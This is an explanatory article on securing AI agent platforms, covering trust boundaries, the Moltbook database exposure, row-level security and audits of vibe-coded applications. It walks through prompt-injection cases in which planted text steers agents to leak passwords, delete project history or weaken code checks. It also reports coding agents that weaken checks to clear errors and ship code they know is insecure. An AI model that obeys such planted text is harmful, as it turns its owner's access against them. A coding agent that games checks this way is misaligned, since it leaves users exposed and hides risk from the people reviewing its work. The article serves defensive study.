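# Security of AI agent platforms: code review, access control and prompt-injection defences

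## What is an AI agent platform, and where can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. An AI agent platform is the service or software that hosts agents, along with their accounts, database, tools and extensions. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

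An agent is useful because it can read its owner's mail, query a company's records and act in someone's name. Anyone who takes control of the agent can do the same things.

### Kinds of platform

Platforms differ in who runs them and in whose text their agents read. Social sites for agents, such as Moltbook, the best known, give each agent an account and let it post, comment and read other agents' posts, so most of what an agent reads there comes from strangers. A personal assistant runs on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's files, mailbox and passwords. The most prominent is OpenClaw, an open-source program first released in November 2025. According to its documentation, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per installation and does not protect users who share an installation from one another. It is therefore not designed for an office where people who don't fully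 trust each other share one assistant.

Enterprise agent builders let staff create agents that work with a company's email, contracts and payments. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin read a software project, edit it and run commands. AI app builders generate a website or app from a plain-language description and put it online. With app builders, attackers usually target the finished product, which may be an ordinary web application with no agent in it, and the people at risk are customers who don't know how the owner built it.

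### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookshop uses an agent to help with orders, and an employee asks it to find late orders and email those customers an apology.

The message first reaches the gateway, the component that receives incoming events and decides which to pass on. This is the first trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and need checking. Two checks belong here, authentication and authorization. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. In this case, the gateway confirms that the message really comes from the employee's account. Authorization means checking whether that party may do what it asks. For example, the employee may be allowed to look up orders but not salaries. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes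 advice on web security, distinguishes between the two because a logged-in user is often not entitled to do everything the system technically can. Many gateways also keep an allowlist, a list of permitted senders, and refuse everyone else.

Next the runtime, the software around the model, assembles the context window, which is all the text the model processes at one time, regardless of who wrote it. This includes the employee's message, the earlier conversation, the platform's standing instructions, notes from long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and any installed skills. A skill is an add-on package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives the agent a new ability. Each input crosses its own trust boundary. For example, a stranger may have written the skill, and a memory note may date from a session weeks ago in which the agent read a hostile web page.

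The model then produces output, and the runtime searches it for a tool call. In the bookshop's case, it finds a database query for late orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls the point where output turns into effects the action boundary. It lists file access, command execution, network traffic and changes to saved state among the things that cross this boundary. The paper recommends that software outside the model check every such request before it takes effect.

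To run the query, the tool presents a credential, a key or password that identifies the requester to the database. This check is another boundary, and the protection it gives depends largely on whose credential the tool uses. If the agent's key opens every table, the database will answer any query the model writes, regardless of the employee's own access rights. Least privilege is the rule of giving each user, program or agent only the access its task needs, such as a key that can only read orders. A sandbox similarly restricts code by running it in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, gives the example of Claude Artifacts, an Anthropic feature that runs generated programs in a locked-down frame of a web page, from which they cannot contact other sites.

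The query's result goes back into the context window, and the model reads it before choosing its next step. Customers wrote parts of that result, including their names, addresses and notes for the courier, so this step is a boundary. It is easy to miss because the data comes from the shop's own database. The loop continues, with one call to the email tool per customer, until the model signals that it is done or reaches a limit on steps. The reply leaves through the gateway, and the platform stores the conversation, perhaps with a summary for long-term memory. Storage is also a boundary. Pirch and colleagues warn that planted text can survive when an agent condenses its memory to save space, and can then influence later sessions.

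Researchers place different numbers of security boundaries along this path. Pirch and colleagues draw three, around the network, the core software and the file system, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list seven in *Clawed and Dangerous*. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes two that a single request may never cross, one between an agent and other agents and one between a registry of add-ons and the developer who installs from it. The gateway is only the first boundary. An honest employee can pass every check there and still set off an attack, because the hostile text comes in later, with the search results.

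### When text becomes action

When the model in an AI agent makes a tool call, the runtime executes a command or sends a message. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) puts it this way: "the model's output is itself a control signal". Any text that reaches the context window can influence which call the model makes. In an ordinary web application, programmers decide in advance what a click on "cancel order" will do. If a customer types instructions into the courier's note, the application just stores them and prints them on a label, and an attacker has to find a bug to make it do more.

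Chen and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to summarize recent problem reports on a project. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords, send it to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so each step is a routine local action, and the attack can succeed without any component malfunctioning. The logs record a series of tool calls that appears legitimate.

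Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database only as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a separation between instructions and data. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers can reduce the risk but may never remove it. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions doesn't solve the problem, because the warning is just more text in the model's input.

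Sources disagree somewhat about how much of established security practice still works for agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes a new class of challenges that existing frameworks were not built for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle agents within the frameworks they already have, because AI systems are IT systems. I think the difference is one of emphasis, since the Forum also recommends conventional controls for tools and for the environment where code runs.

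The model is the new component in an AI agent platform. The gateway, database and credentials around it fail in the same ways they do in older systems.

### Three weaknesses

Some flaws exist before a platform has any users. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI agent that writes nearly all the code, with little or no human review. For example, a shop owner describes an order page, sees that it works and publishes it without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, and Willison soon argued for distinguishing it from professional work, where a developer reads and tests what the model wrote. The distinction has since become less clear. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for software in serious use.

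Unreviewed code is a security problem because normal use doesn't reveal a missing check. A page can show customers their own orders correctly and still show them someone else's if they request it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) traces flaws in publicly deployed applications to security requirements that agents lost track of while working, that they put below getting features running, or that never came up. In its tests, agents also sometimes identified a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

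The second weakness is broken access control, where missing or incomplete authorization checks let users reach data or actions not meant for them. In OWASP's example, a bank customer changes the account number in a web address and may then see someone else's transactions. Agents add another version of this weakness when the agent itself has more access than the people who use it. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Anyone who can steer such an agent can use its access, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

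Prompt injection, the third, is a way to steer the agent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent, as when a customer types a message meant to override a support bot's refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read later. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where planted instructions lead an agent into harmful actions. The indirect form is harder for a platform to keep out because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

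Each weakness makes the others worse. Suppose the bookshop's owner vibe-coded its website without reviewing the code, which checks that a visitor has logged in but not which orders belong to that visitor. This access flaw lets a stranger who opens an account edit the courier's note on every order, and so put text where the agent will read it. The next morning, the employee asks about late orders, and the agent reads a note with instructions to email the full customer list to an outside address. It can comply because its key gives it access to every table and its email tool accepts any recipient.

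Suppose the same agent also maintains the website. A second planted note leads it to weaken another check in the code, and because nobody reviews the agent's changes, the hole remains after the owner deletes both notes. A key with narrower access would have protected most of the customer list, and a reviewer might have caught the weakened check, but neither would have stopped the agent from treating hostile text as instructions.

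### How flaws come to light

A security audit is a systematic examination of code, configuration and design for flaws. An auditor of the bookshop would read the order page's code and notice that it never checks whether the order belongs to the visitor. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in, to find out what an attacker could do. Testers of the bookshop would log in as an ordinary customer and try to change a stranger's order. According to NIST's glossary entry on *penetration testing*, most such tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one alone. This makes them well suited to platforms where such combinations cause the worst outcomes.

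Flaws in software that many people run are usually announced in a security advisory, a published notice that describes the flaw, its effects and the versions it affects. Many flaws also receive a public identifier called a CVE. One advisory for OpenClaw in the public database OSV describes a chain much like the bookshop's. The program had a hand-written list of settings that the agent must not change, but the list became outdated as developers added new settings. If a model influenced by planted text had access to a tool reserved for the owner, it could therefore rewrite settings that governed command execution and the forwarding of credentials, and the changes could survive a restart. The developers replaced the list with an allowlist of settings that the agent may change, so new settings are now protected by default.

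## How can one missing database rule expose a whole platform?

In the bookshop example, a customer could edit other people's orders because the website's code never checked whose orders they were. On many newer sites, the visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, with no such code in between, so the database has to make every authorization check itself. If nobody has written access rules for the database, any visitor can read or change whatever it holds. Moltbook, the social site for agents, exposed the credentials of every account this way in January 2026.

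### How a browser reaches the database

In a traditional web application, the browser reaches the database through a program on a server. That program holds the database password and handles only the kinds of request its programmers wrote code for. If they forget an access check on the orders page, outsiders may be able to see the orders, but they still can't read the salaries table if no page uses it.

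Developers who use Supabase, a hosting company popular with vibe coders, don't have to write or run that middle program. Supabase runs Postgres, a widely used open-source database, and adds a Data API, which automatically gives each table its own web address. A script in the web page can request, say, the ten latest messages from that address, and the Data API turns the request into a database query.

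The script has to send a key with each request, so anyone can find the key with the browser's developer tools. This is by design. Supabase's *Securing your data* explains that the key "can identify your project, but it is not a secret", and tells developers to combine it with rules inside the database. The rules are necessary because a visitor can copy the key and write their own requests, including ones the page has no button for. Hiding a column on the page or leaving out a "delete" button therefore does not protect the data.

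The key also determines which role a request runs under. A role is a named database account with its own permissions, and Supabase uses three for the Data API. A request with only the public key runs as `anon`, the role for users who haven't logged in. According to Supabase's *Understanding API Keys*, once a user logs in, their requests also carry a signed token with their identity and run as `authenticated`. The third role, `service_role`, has elevated privileges and is for the owner's server programs.

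### Grants and row-level security

Postgres applies two layers of control to these roles. A grant is a permission that lets a role access a table at all. Row-level security (RLS) controls which rows the role may read or change. Developers turn on RLS separately for each table and then write policies, which are conditions that Postgres checks against each row.

If a role has no grant, Postgres rejects the query before checking any policy. If the role has a grant and RLS is off, there is no second check. Supabase's *Row Level Security* guide also warns that adding policies doesn't remove grants, so a developer who tightens one layer should still check the other.

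Both layers allow separate rules for each operation. A developer can let strangers read a table without letting them insert, update or delete anything, and can write one policy for reading and a stricter one for changes. A policy for changes can check the existing row to decide whether the user may change it. It can also check the new contents, for example to stop a user from saving a message under someone else's name.

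### A worked example

Suppose a small site keeps private messages in one table. Each row has a number, its owner's identity and the text. There are two rows, one belonging to Ana and one to Ben. If someone requests every row through the Data API, the result depends on who is asking and how the developer set up the table. All three roles have a grant to read, except in the first row below.

| Set-up | Stranger (`anon`) | Ana, logged in (`authenticated`) | Server program (`service_role`) |
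|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | Error | Error | Error |
| Grant, RLS off | Both messages | Both messages | Both messages |
| Grant, RLS on, no policy | Nothing | Nothing | Both messages |
| Grant, RLS on, owner-only policy | Nothing | Ana's message | Both messages |
| Grant, RLS on, always-true policy | Both messages | Both messages | Both messages |

With no grant, even the server program gets an error. Its role can skip RLS, but it still needs permission to reach the table.

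With a grant and no RLS, strangers get everything. If the grant also covers changes, they can rewrite Ana's message or delete Ben's.

Switching RLS on without writing a policy closes the table to ordinary users. *Row Level Security*, a page in the documentation for MikroORM, a library for working with databases, describes this as a "deny-all switch" and a safe starting point. Ana gets an empty list instead of an error, and can't see even her own message. The table's owner, database superusers and `service_role` still see everything.

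This site needs the owner-only policy. Its condition, `auth.uid() = user_id`, compares the identity in the requester's token with the identity stored in the row. Ana and Ben each match only their own row. A stranger has no identity to compare, so their request matches no rows.

An always-true policy has `true` as its condition, so every row passes. That is sensible for public data such as a list of blog posts, but on private messages it has the same effect as having no RLS, even though the dashboard still shows RLS as on. Restricting the policy to logged-in users helps little if anyone can open an account. By default, Postgres shows a row if any one policy allows it, so adding an owner-only policy later won't protect the messages until someone deletes the always-true one.

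When Ana uses the site, the page requests only her own messages. With no grant, or with RLS and no policy, the page is visibly broken. With the other three set-ups it works and looks the same, even though two of them expose Ben's messages to everyone. A vibe coder who tests the site by using it will therefore fix the set-ups that fail safely but can't notice the two that expose messages. Finding those requires sending a request that the page would never send.

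### What row rules don't cover

Row-level security (RLS) restricts access to rows but not to individual columns. Suppose a site for agents keeps each agent's name, score and secret login token in one row, and the developer writes a policy that lets anyone read every row because profiles are public. The policy makes the profiles readable as intended, but it also exposes every token. Even if the web page displays only the name and score, a visitor can request the token column directly.

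For sensitive data such as salaries, Supabase (2026), in its *Security Retro* for 2025, recommends Postgres column-level privileges, which developers can use alongside RLS. A table-wide grant covers every column, so the developer has to replace it with one that lists only the permitted columns. Keeping secrets in a separate table with no public grant is simpler and probably harder to get wrong.

Views and functions can also get around the policies. A view is a saved query that other queries can treat as a table. An earlier edition of Supabase's *row level security* guide explains that views bypass RLS by default because they usually run with the rights of the powerful role that created them. Since version 15, Postgres has had a setting that applies the policies for the user querying the view. Functions are small programs stored in the database, and some of them also run with their creator's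 rights. Supabase's *Securing your API* tells developers to review every such function and restrict each one to the roles that need it.

Server keys are a larger exception. Supabase's secret keys and older `service_role` keys bypass RLS altogether. If one of them reaches the browser, the database's policies don't restrict anyone who copies it. A naming mistake is enough to cause this, because web frameworks copy settings whose names start with a certain prefix into the script that visitors download. Supabase's *API keys* guide warns developers never to use that prefix for a secret key. The older keys expire only after about ten years. The newer ones are easier to revoke, and since 2025 Supabase has automatically revoked any it detects in public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. An AI agent that holds a secret or `service_role` key also bypasses RLS, whoever is giving it instructions.

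### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook became famous at the end of January 2026, when people shared screenshots of agents that seemed to be founding religions and looking for ways to talk in private. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a Supabase key in the page's script within minutes. The key was of a type that is meant to be public. When they used it to request a few rows from the table of agents, the database returned the login tokens of some of the site's most popular agents. With working rules, it would have returned an error or an empty list.

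The researchers mapped the rest of the database using hints in its error messages and a feature of its GraphQL interface that lists what a database contains. About 4.75 million records were open, including 1.5 million tokens that each gave full control of an agent's account, and private messages from 4,060 conversations. Some of the messages contained keys for other companies' services, including OpenAI's. The keys' owners had shared them assuming the messages were private, so a fault at Moltbook also exposed their accounts with those companies.

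Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million tokens, or 88 agents per owner. The site had no limit on registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that registering a million agents would take minutes. The number of people whose email addresses leaked is less clear. Wiz's headline gives 35,000 addresses, but by Wiz's own counts, the two tables that held them covered more than 17,000 owners and 29,631 people who had signed up for a forthcoming product, over 46,000 in total. Wiz doesn't explain the difference. Some people may be in both tables, and some owners may have had no address on file, since one of Wiz's test requests skipped owners without one.

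Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the fault 18 minutes later. At 23:29 the maintainer closed the tables of agents, owners and site administrators. The private messages stayed open until a second fix at 00:13 on 1 February, which also covered votes, follows and notifications. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still change posts, and the maintainer blocked this 13 minutes later. The researchers then found three more open tables, including the one with the 29,631 email addresses. The last fix came at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message.

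Wiz attributes the whole exposure to a single configuration setting. The same protection, RLS, was missing throughout, but repairs took four rounds because it applies to one table at a time and the tables were fixed that way. Anyone fixing such a site under pressure will start with the tables they remember, so a complete list of tables, with the grants and policies on each, would have been a better place to begin. The owner also has to replace every exposed token, because securing a table doesn't invalidate tokens that someone has already copied.

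### Why write access was worse

The third repair closed the most dangerous hole, which let strangers edit any post without logging in. Letting them read posts was fine, since posts on a social site are supposed to be public. To prove the editing flaw, the researchers replaced the text of a live post with a harmless note. The researchers could not restore the original once the maintainer had blocked changes, and the Moltbook team deleted the note a few hours later.

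On a site for human readers, such a flaw lets attackers deface pages and impersonate other users. On Moltbook the readers were agents, so an attacker could have written instructions into a popular post and waited for agents to read them. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which can have access to its owner's files, mail and passwords. An attacker who could edit the database, rather than only read what Moltbook had stored, could therefore try to reach whatever thousands of agents had access to elsewhere.

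It isn't known how many of those agents would have obeyed, and Wiz doesn't report that anyone used the flaw to attack them. Wiz does say that the exposure calls into question the integrity of the site's posts, votes and scores from that period. Stolen tokens could achieve the same result, since their holder could post as a well-known agent through the site's normal interface.

The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the fault independently of Wiz, and 404 Media reported the discovery. Two separate finds within days of the site becoming popular suggest that the fault was easy to spot, and others may well have found it without telling anyone.

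### The same fault in other applications

Before Moltbook, a similar problem affected websites built with Lovable, an AI app builder. CVE-2025-48757, a vulnerability record from May 2025, describes insufficient row-level security (RLS) in sites that customers had generated up to mid-April 2025. Outsiders could read or write tables in those sites' databases without logging in. Matt Palmer, who reported the flaw and worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, scanned 1,645 Lovable projects and found inadequate rules in 170 of them.

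Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. Supabase takes a similar position. The *Security Retro* says that Supabase secures the platform and that customers remain responsible for the security of their applications. This division of legal duties may be reasonable, since only the customer knows whether a table is meant to be public. In practice, however, it leaves the decision with someone who may never have heard of RLS and who chose an app builder to avoid learning about databases.

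Nagli told Nolan that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications, but didn't give a number. By October 2026, repairing such applications was a source of work. *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder* (Naryzhnykh, 2026) describes a routine for taking over responsibility for applications made with the app builders Lovable, Bolt and v0, and for checking and patching the rules those tools wrote. The article tests the routine on a sample database written by hand to imitate the tools' output, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

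### Supabase changes its defaults

Until 2026, Supabase's default settings made this mistake easy. When anyone created a table in the database's standard "public" area, all three roles automatically received permission to read, insert, update and delete its data. Unless RLS was on, the table was open to strangers as soon as it was created.

Supabase had tried to fix this problem by encouraging the use of RLS. During 2025 it switched RLS on by default for tables created by hand in its dashboard, put warning labels on unprotected tables and began sending their owners email alerts. The default didn't cover tables created with SQL commands or other tools, which AI agents usually use. For those tables, owners could install an optional trigger that switches RLS on automatically. These measures were all available before Moltbook became popular, but they didn't prevent the exposure. Wiz doesn't say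 how Moltbook's tables were created or whether anyone received a warning.

On 28 April 2026, three months after the Moltbook case, Supabase (2026) announced that it would stop making new tables reachable automatically. A developer must now write an explicit grant before the Data API can use a table. The announcement doesn't mention Moltbook. Supabase said the old defaults dated from a time when a person reviewed each database change and enabled RLS along the way. Agents, scripts and AI platforms now create tables too, often without human review.

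*Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) cites company figures showing that agents were creating about 60% of the databases on Supabase's platform in December 2026. It also reports a broadcast interview in which Harold Giménez, a Supabase vice president, said that the company wants agents to be able to do their job without human intervention, and that this raises the question of how to secure everything when nobody is looking. An explicit grant is a partial answer because it appears as a line in the code, where a reviewer or an automated check can find it, and without it the table stays closed, however the table was created.

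Supabase let owners of new projects choose the new behaviour from 28 April and gradually made it the default for new projects from 30 May. It set 30 October as the date for existing projects.

That last step probably took place, but official confirmation is hard to find. Ten days beforehand, Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026), an article on a small trade news site, reported that the date still stood. On 1 November, *Supabase RLS policy checker* (2026) by Abbi Labs, which sells security scans for AI-built applications, referred to the change as having happened. Supabase's release notes from mid-October to mid-November, as collected in Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026), neither confirm the change nor announce a delay. On 11 November, *Securing your API* still said that Supabase "is changing" the default. The same guide provides a query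 that lists the permissions new tables receive, so owners can check their own projects instead of relying on the announced date.

### What the new defaults leave open

The change applies only to new tables. Existing tables keep their grants, so a site that was open to strangers on 29 October was still open on 31 October unless its owner had acted. Supabase's Security Advisor, a tool that scans projects for misconfigurations, flags tables that need attention, but someone has to act on its warnings.

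Under the new rules, an agent can still expose a new table while fixing a permission error. Suppose it builds a site like Moltbook, creates a table of posts, loads the page and gets a "permission denied" message. The message includes the exact command to grant the missing permission, which Supabase presents as an advantage because an agent can correct itself. But the hint covers only the grant, so if the agent runs the command, sees the page work and moves on without enabling RLS, the table is open to strangers again.

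Supabase's instructions tell developers to treat the grant, RLS and the policies as one unit, and the company publishes a skill that teaches coding agents to do so. An agent with that skill may well get all three right. Without it, an agent sees an error message that leads it to add the grant, after which the page appears to work, so it may not go on to set up RLS and the policies.

The new default should help most with tables that the web page never uses. Nothing fails when such a table stays closed, so the agent has no reason to open it. Moltbook's tables of site administrators and identity checks may have been of this kind, although Wiz doesn't say which tables the site's pages needed. A table that the agent never configures is now unreachable instead of public, which is an improvement even if agents continue to write poor policies for the tables they do configure.

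Several of the problems described earlier remain. An always-true policy still exposes a table that has an explicit grant, a public row can still include a secret column, and secret keys still bypass RLS. Supabase also notes that every role can call new functions even after automatic exposure is switched off in the settings, because a broader Postgres default grants that permission. Removing the permission takes an extra command, which can break policies that rely on the affected functions.

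Other changes in 2026 made databases harder to explore from outside. According to its changelog, Supabase (2026) stopped giving new projects automatic GraphQL access, and later turned off the listing feature that Wiz had used to map Moltbook's tables. Strangers with only the older public key also lost access to a machine-readable description of the tables. These changes slow down an attacker who doesn't know what a database contains, but they don't protect a table that lacks rules and has an easily guessed name, such as "messages" or "users".

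A new version of the company's command-line tool, released on 2 November, prompts for confirmation before it changes a live project and defaults to "no". According to the notes Releasebot collected, an unattended script must include an option that gives consent in advance. An agent can add that option itself, so the confirmation prompt guards mainly against accidents.

Write access is also harder to test than read access. Abbi Labs acknowledges that outside scanners, including its own, can safely test only whether strangers can read a table, because testing whether they can change it means changing someone's data. The tester that Supabase added to its dashboard in April 2026 also runs only read queries, according to the Supabase changelog. A site could therefore pass these tests while still letting anyone rewrite its posts, as Moltbook did after its first two repairs.

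Developers can look for such holes by listing every policy and grant and searching for conditions that are always true. They can also test a copy of the database that contains no real data. Supabase recommends grants, policies and automated tests for every exposed table. For the messages table, a useful test would log in as Ana and try to read, edit and delete Ben's message, then try all three again as a stranger. If any attempt succeeds, the rules are wrong, even if the page seems to work.

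## How often is machine-generated code insecure, and why?

Researchers found Moltbook's fault because they went looking for one, so the case can't show how common such faults are. Measuring that requires choosing a set of applications before knowing which are flawed, then examining them all. Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng did this in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications, randomly picked 200 of those that were live on the internet, and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 (91%).

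Matt Palmer's scan of Lovable projects found inadequate database rules in only about 10% of them. That is lower than the rate Deng and colleagues found, probably mostly because Palmer tested for a single fault and they looked for any kind of flaw.

### The audit of 200 live applications

Vibe-coded applications carry no label, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for projects containing either Claude Code's settings folder or a line that the tool Lovable adds to web pages. They found 74,800 projects. Removing tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large projects left 38,078. They then kept only those in which an AI agent had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and accounted for at least 90% of both commits and lines of code.

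Almost all of the remaining 9,041 were web applications. The median project had about 8,250 lines of code, and the median time from first to last commit was just over eight days. It seems unlikely that anyone read most of this code closely, although the study did not directly record how much review each project received.

Of the 8,695 web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the audit covered a random sample of 200 of these. AI agents searched each of the 200 for flaws, and a flaw counted only if two of the researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it.

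The audit confirmed 1,186 flaws, with a median of six per flawed application. The researchers rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high severity. Broken access control was the most common category and affected 64% of the applications. Injection, in which untrusted text runs as part of a database query, a web page or a command, affected 54%, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information and let outsiders run commands on its server.

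An application with one minor flaw counts toward the 91% figure as much as one with a dozen serious flaws. The 64% figure for broken access control is more informative because the researchers rated about four in five of those flaws as critical or high severity.

Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had fewer flaws than those above 20,000 lines, about two each compared with twelve, but almost four times as many per thousand lines.

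All of these applications have public code on GitHub and were made by people who used Claude Code or Lovable and left the tool's marks in place. Private company software could be better or worse. The main results were similar for both tools, so they are less likely to reflect a quirk of one product.

### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two of the researchers read the code, its history and any nearby comments, and described how the flaw arose. They grouped the descriptions into eight failure modes.

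| Failure mode | What happens | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The request doesn't mention a necessary protection, and the agent leaves it out | 658 (55.5%) |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that is only good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the code but not others | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a check | 100 (8.4%) |
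| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user doesn't know about | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations | Nobody returns to a task marked "to do" | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The user's instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 (0.8%) |

More than half of the flaws break security rules that the request doesn't state. The bookshop's missing ownership check would be one example. A shop owner who asks for an order page doesn't think to mention this check, but experienced programmers add it without being told.

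Incomplete change propagation is easiest to see in code. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a secret key and placed it in front of a new group of addresses. Simplified, the result looked like this:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)  // new: needs a key
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)      // old: open to anyone
```

The first line protects every address that begins with `/api/v1`. The second address is older and begins differently, so requests to it never reach the check. Eleven old routes stayed open this way, much as some tables did during Moltbook's piecemeal repairs.

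Forgotten obligations are rarer but usually serious, and the researchers rated 90% of them critical or high. One login page went live in roughly this state:

```js
const user = await storage.getUserByEmail(email)
// TODO: check the password
req.login({ userId: user.id })
```

The code looked up the account for an email address and logged the visitor in without checking a password. The agent had put off the password check because the users table had no password column yet, and nobody added the check later. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer.

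Demo-oriented design can look like security to someone who skims the code. One application "encrypted" login tokens before storing them in the browser:

```js
encrypt(text) { return btoa(text) }  // Base64, for the demo
```

Base64 is a way of rewriting data in a limited set of characters. It involves no key, and anyone can reverse it.

Other flaws arose when an agent tried to make an error go away. When login through Supabase failed in one project, the agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. Another application exported database backups into its project folder and relied on the user to keep them out of GitHub. The user published the whole folder, including customers' email addresses and scrambled passwords.

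The counts depend on what evidence each flaw left behind. A "to do" comment shows that the agent postponed a task, but there is usually no record of why a check was never written. Some of the 658 flaws attributed to hidden security rules may therefore have had another cause. The count of nine for insecure instructions is probably too low, because the researchers could only count these cases when the user had left the instructions in the project.

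### Giving agents the same task again

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat these mistakes. They chose 70 of the flaws and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature, without mentioning the security requirement, and checked whether the flaw came back.

The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with its default tools and the kind of short prompt a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Every task ran three times in each configuration, for 1,680 runs in total.

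| Configuration | Runs with the flaw, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 (11.0%) |
| Security-hardening skill installed | 25 (11.9%) |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Baseline | 54 (25.7%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 (39.5%) |
| Detailed professional prompt | 96 (45.7%) |

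The "ready for production" result is surprising because the phrase contains no security advice. It suggests that the model could often avoid the flaw but did so only when the request called for a finished product. The agents' logs support this interpretation. In 90 of the 434 failing runs (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

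The detailed professional prompt made the results much worse. It gave technical instructions for the feature, and agents appear from the logs to have followed them literally and used less judgment of their own. None of the prompts stated the relevant security requirement. A detailed prompt that did might have done well, so this result doesn't show that detailed prompts are harmful in general.

With the hardening skill, flaws from hidden security rules came back in 6 of 66 runs, down from 16 without it. The skill made no difference to forgotten obligations, which came back in 6 of 21 runs either way. A general checklist can remind an agent to validate input, but it may not prompt the agent to return to a task that someone postponed.

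Seventy flaws are enough to detect large effects. Each configuration had 210 runs, but the effective sample is smaller because three runs of the same task are not independent. Even if each task counts only once, chance alone would rarely produce the improvements from the production prompt and the skill, or the deterioration with the professional prompt. The experiment can't show whether moving from Terra to Sol helps, because the stronger model did worse than the baseline by only one run. It also can't rank the production prompt against the skill, because their results differed by only two runs.

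The 25.7% baseline measures how often the original flaw recurred on tasks where an agent had already introduced it, not how often agents write insecure code in general. The researchers looked only for that flaw, so a run could avoid it and introduce a different one. They don't report how often the requested feature worked, which matters if a more cautious agent also breaks more things. All three models belong to one OpenAI family, so other companies' models may respond differently to the same prompts.

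Chance also affects whether the code is secure. Three identical runs gave different results for 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, so a vibe coder could get a secure login page one day and an insecure one the next from the same request.

### Working code and secure code

Unlike the replay experiment, which started from agents' mistakes, SusVibes, a benchmark first released in December 2025, starts from mistakes that people made. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built its 186 tasks from security fixes in 100 open-source Python projects. For each task, they took the project as it stood just before the fix, deleted the flawed feature, and had an agent rewrite it from a description of what the feature should do. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and a second, hidden set checked for the original security flaw.

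The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, got 57.0% of the features working, but only 11.8% of all the features were both working and secure. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure, even though its instructions included a general reminder to consider security.

In one task, an agent had to write a function for Django, a popular web framework, that checks a password against the stored version. The function gave the right answers, but when an account had no usable password, it returned immediately without doing the usual slow calculation. An attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the replies. Ordinary users would not notice this flaw, and tests of whether the login works would still pass.

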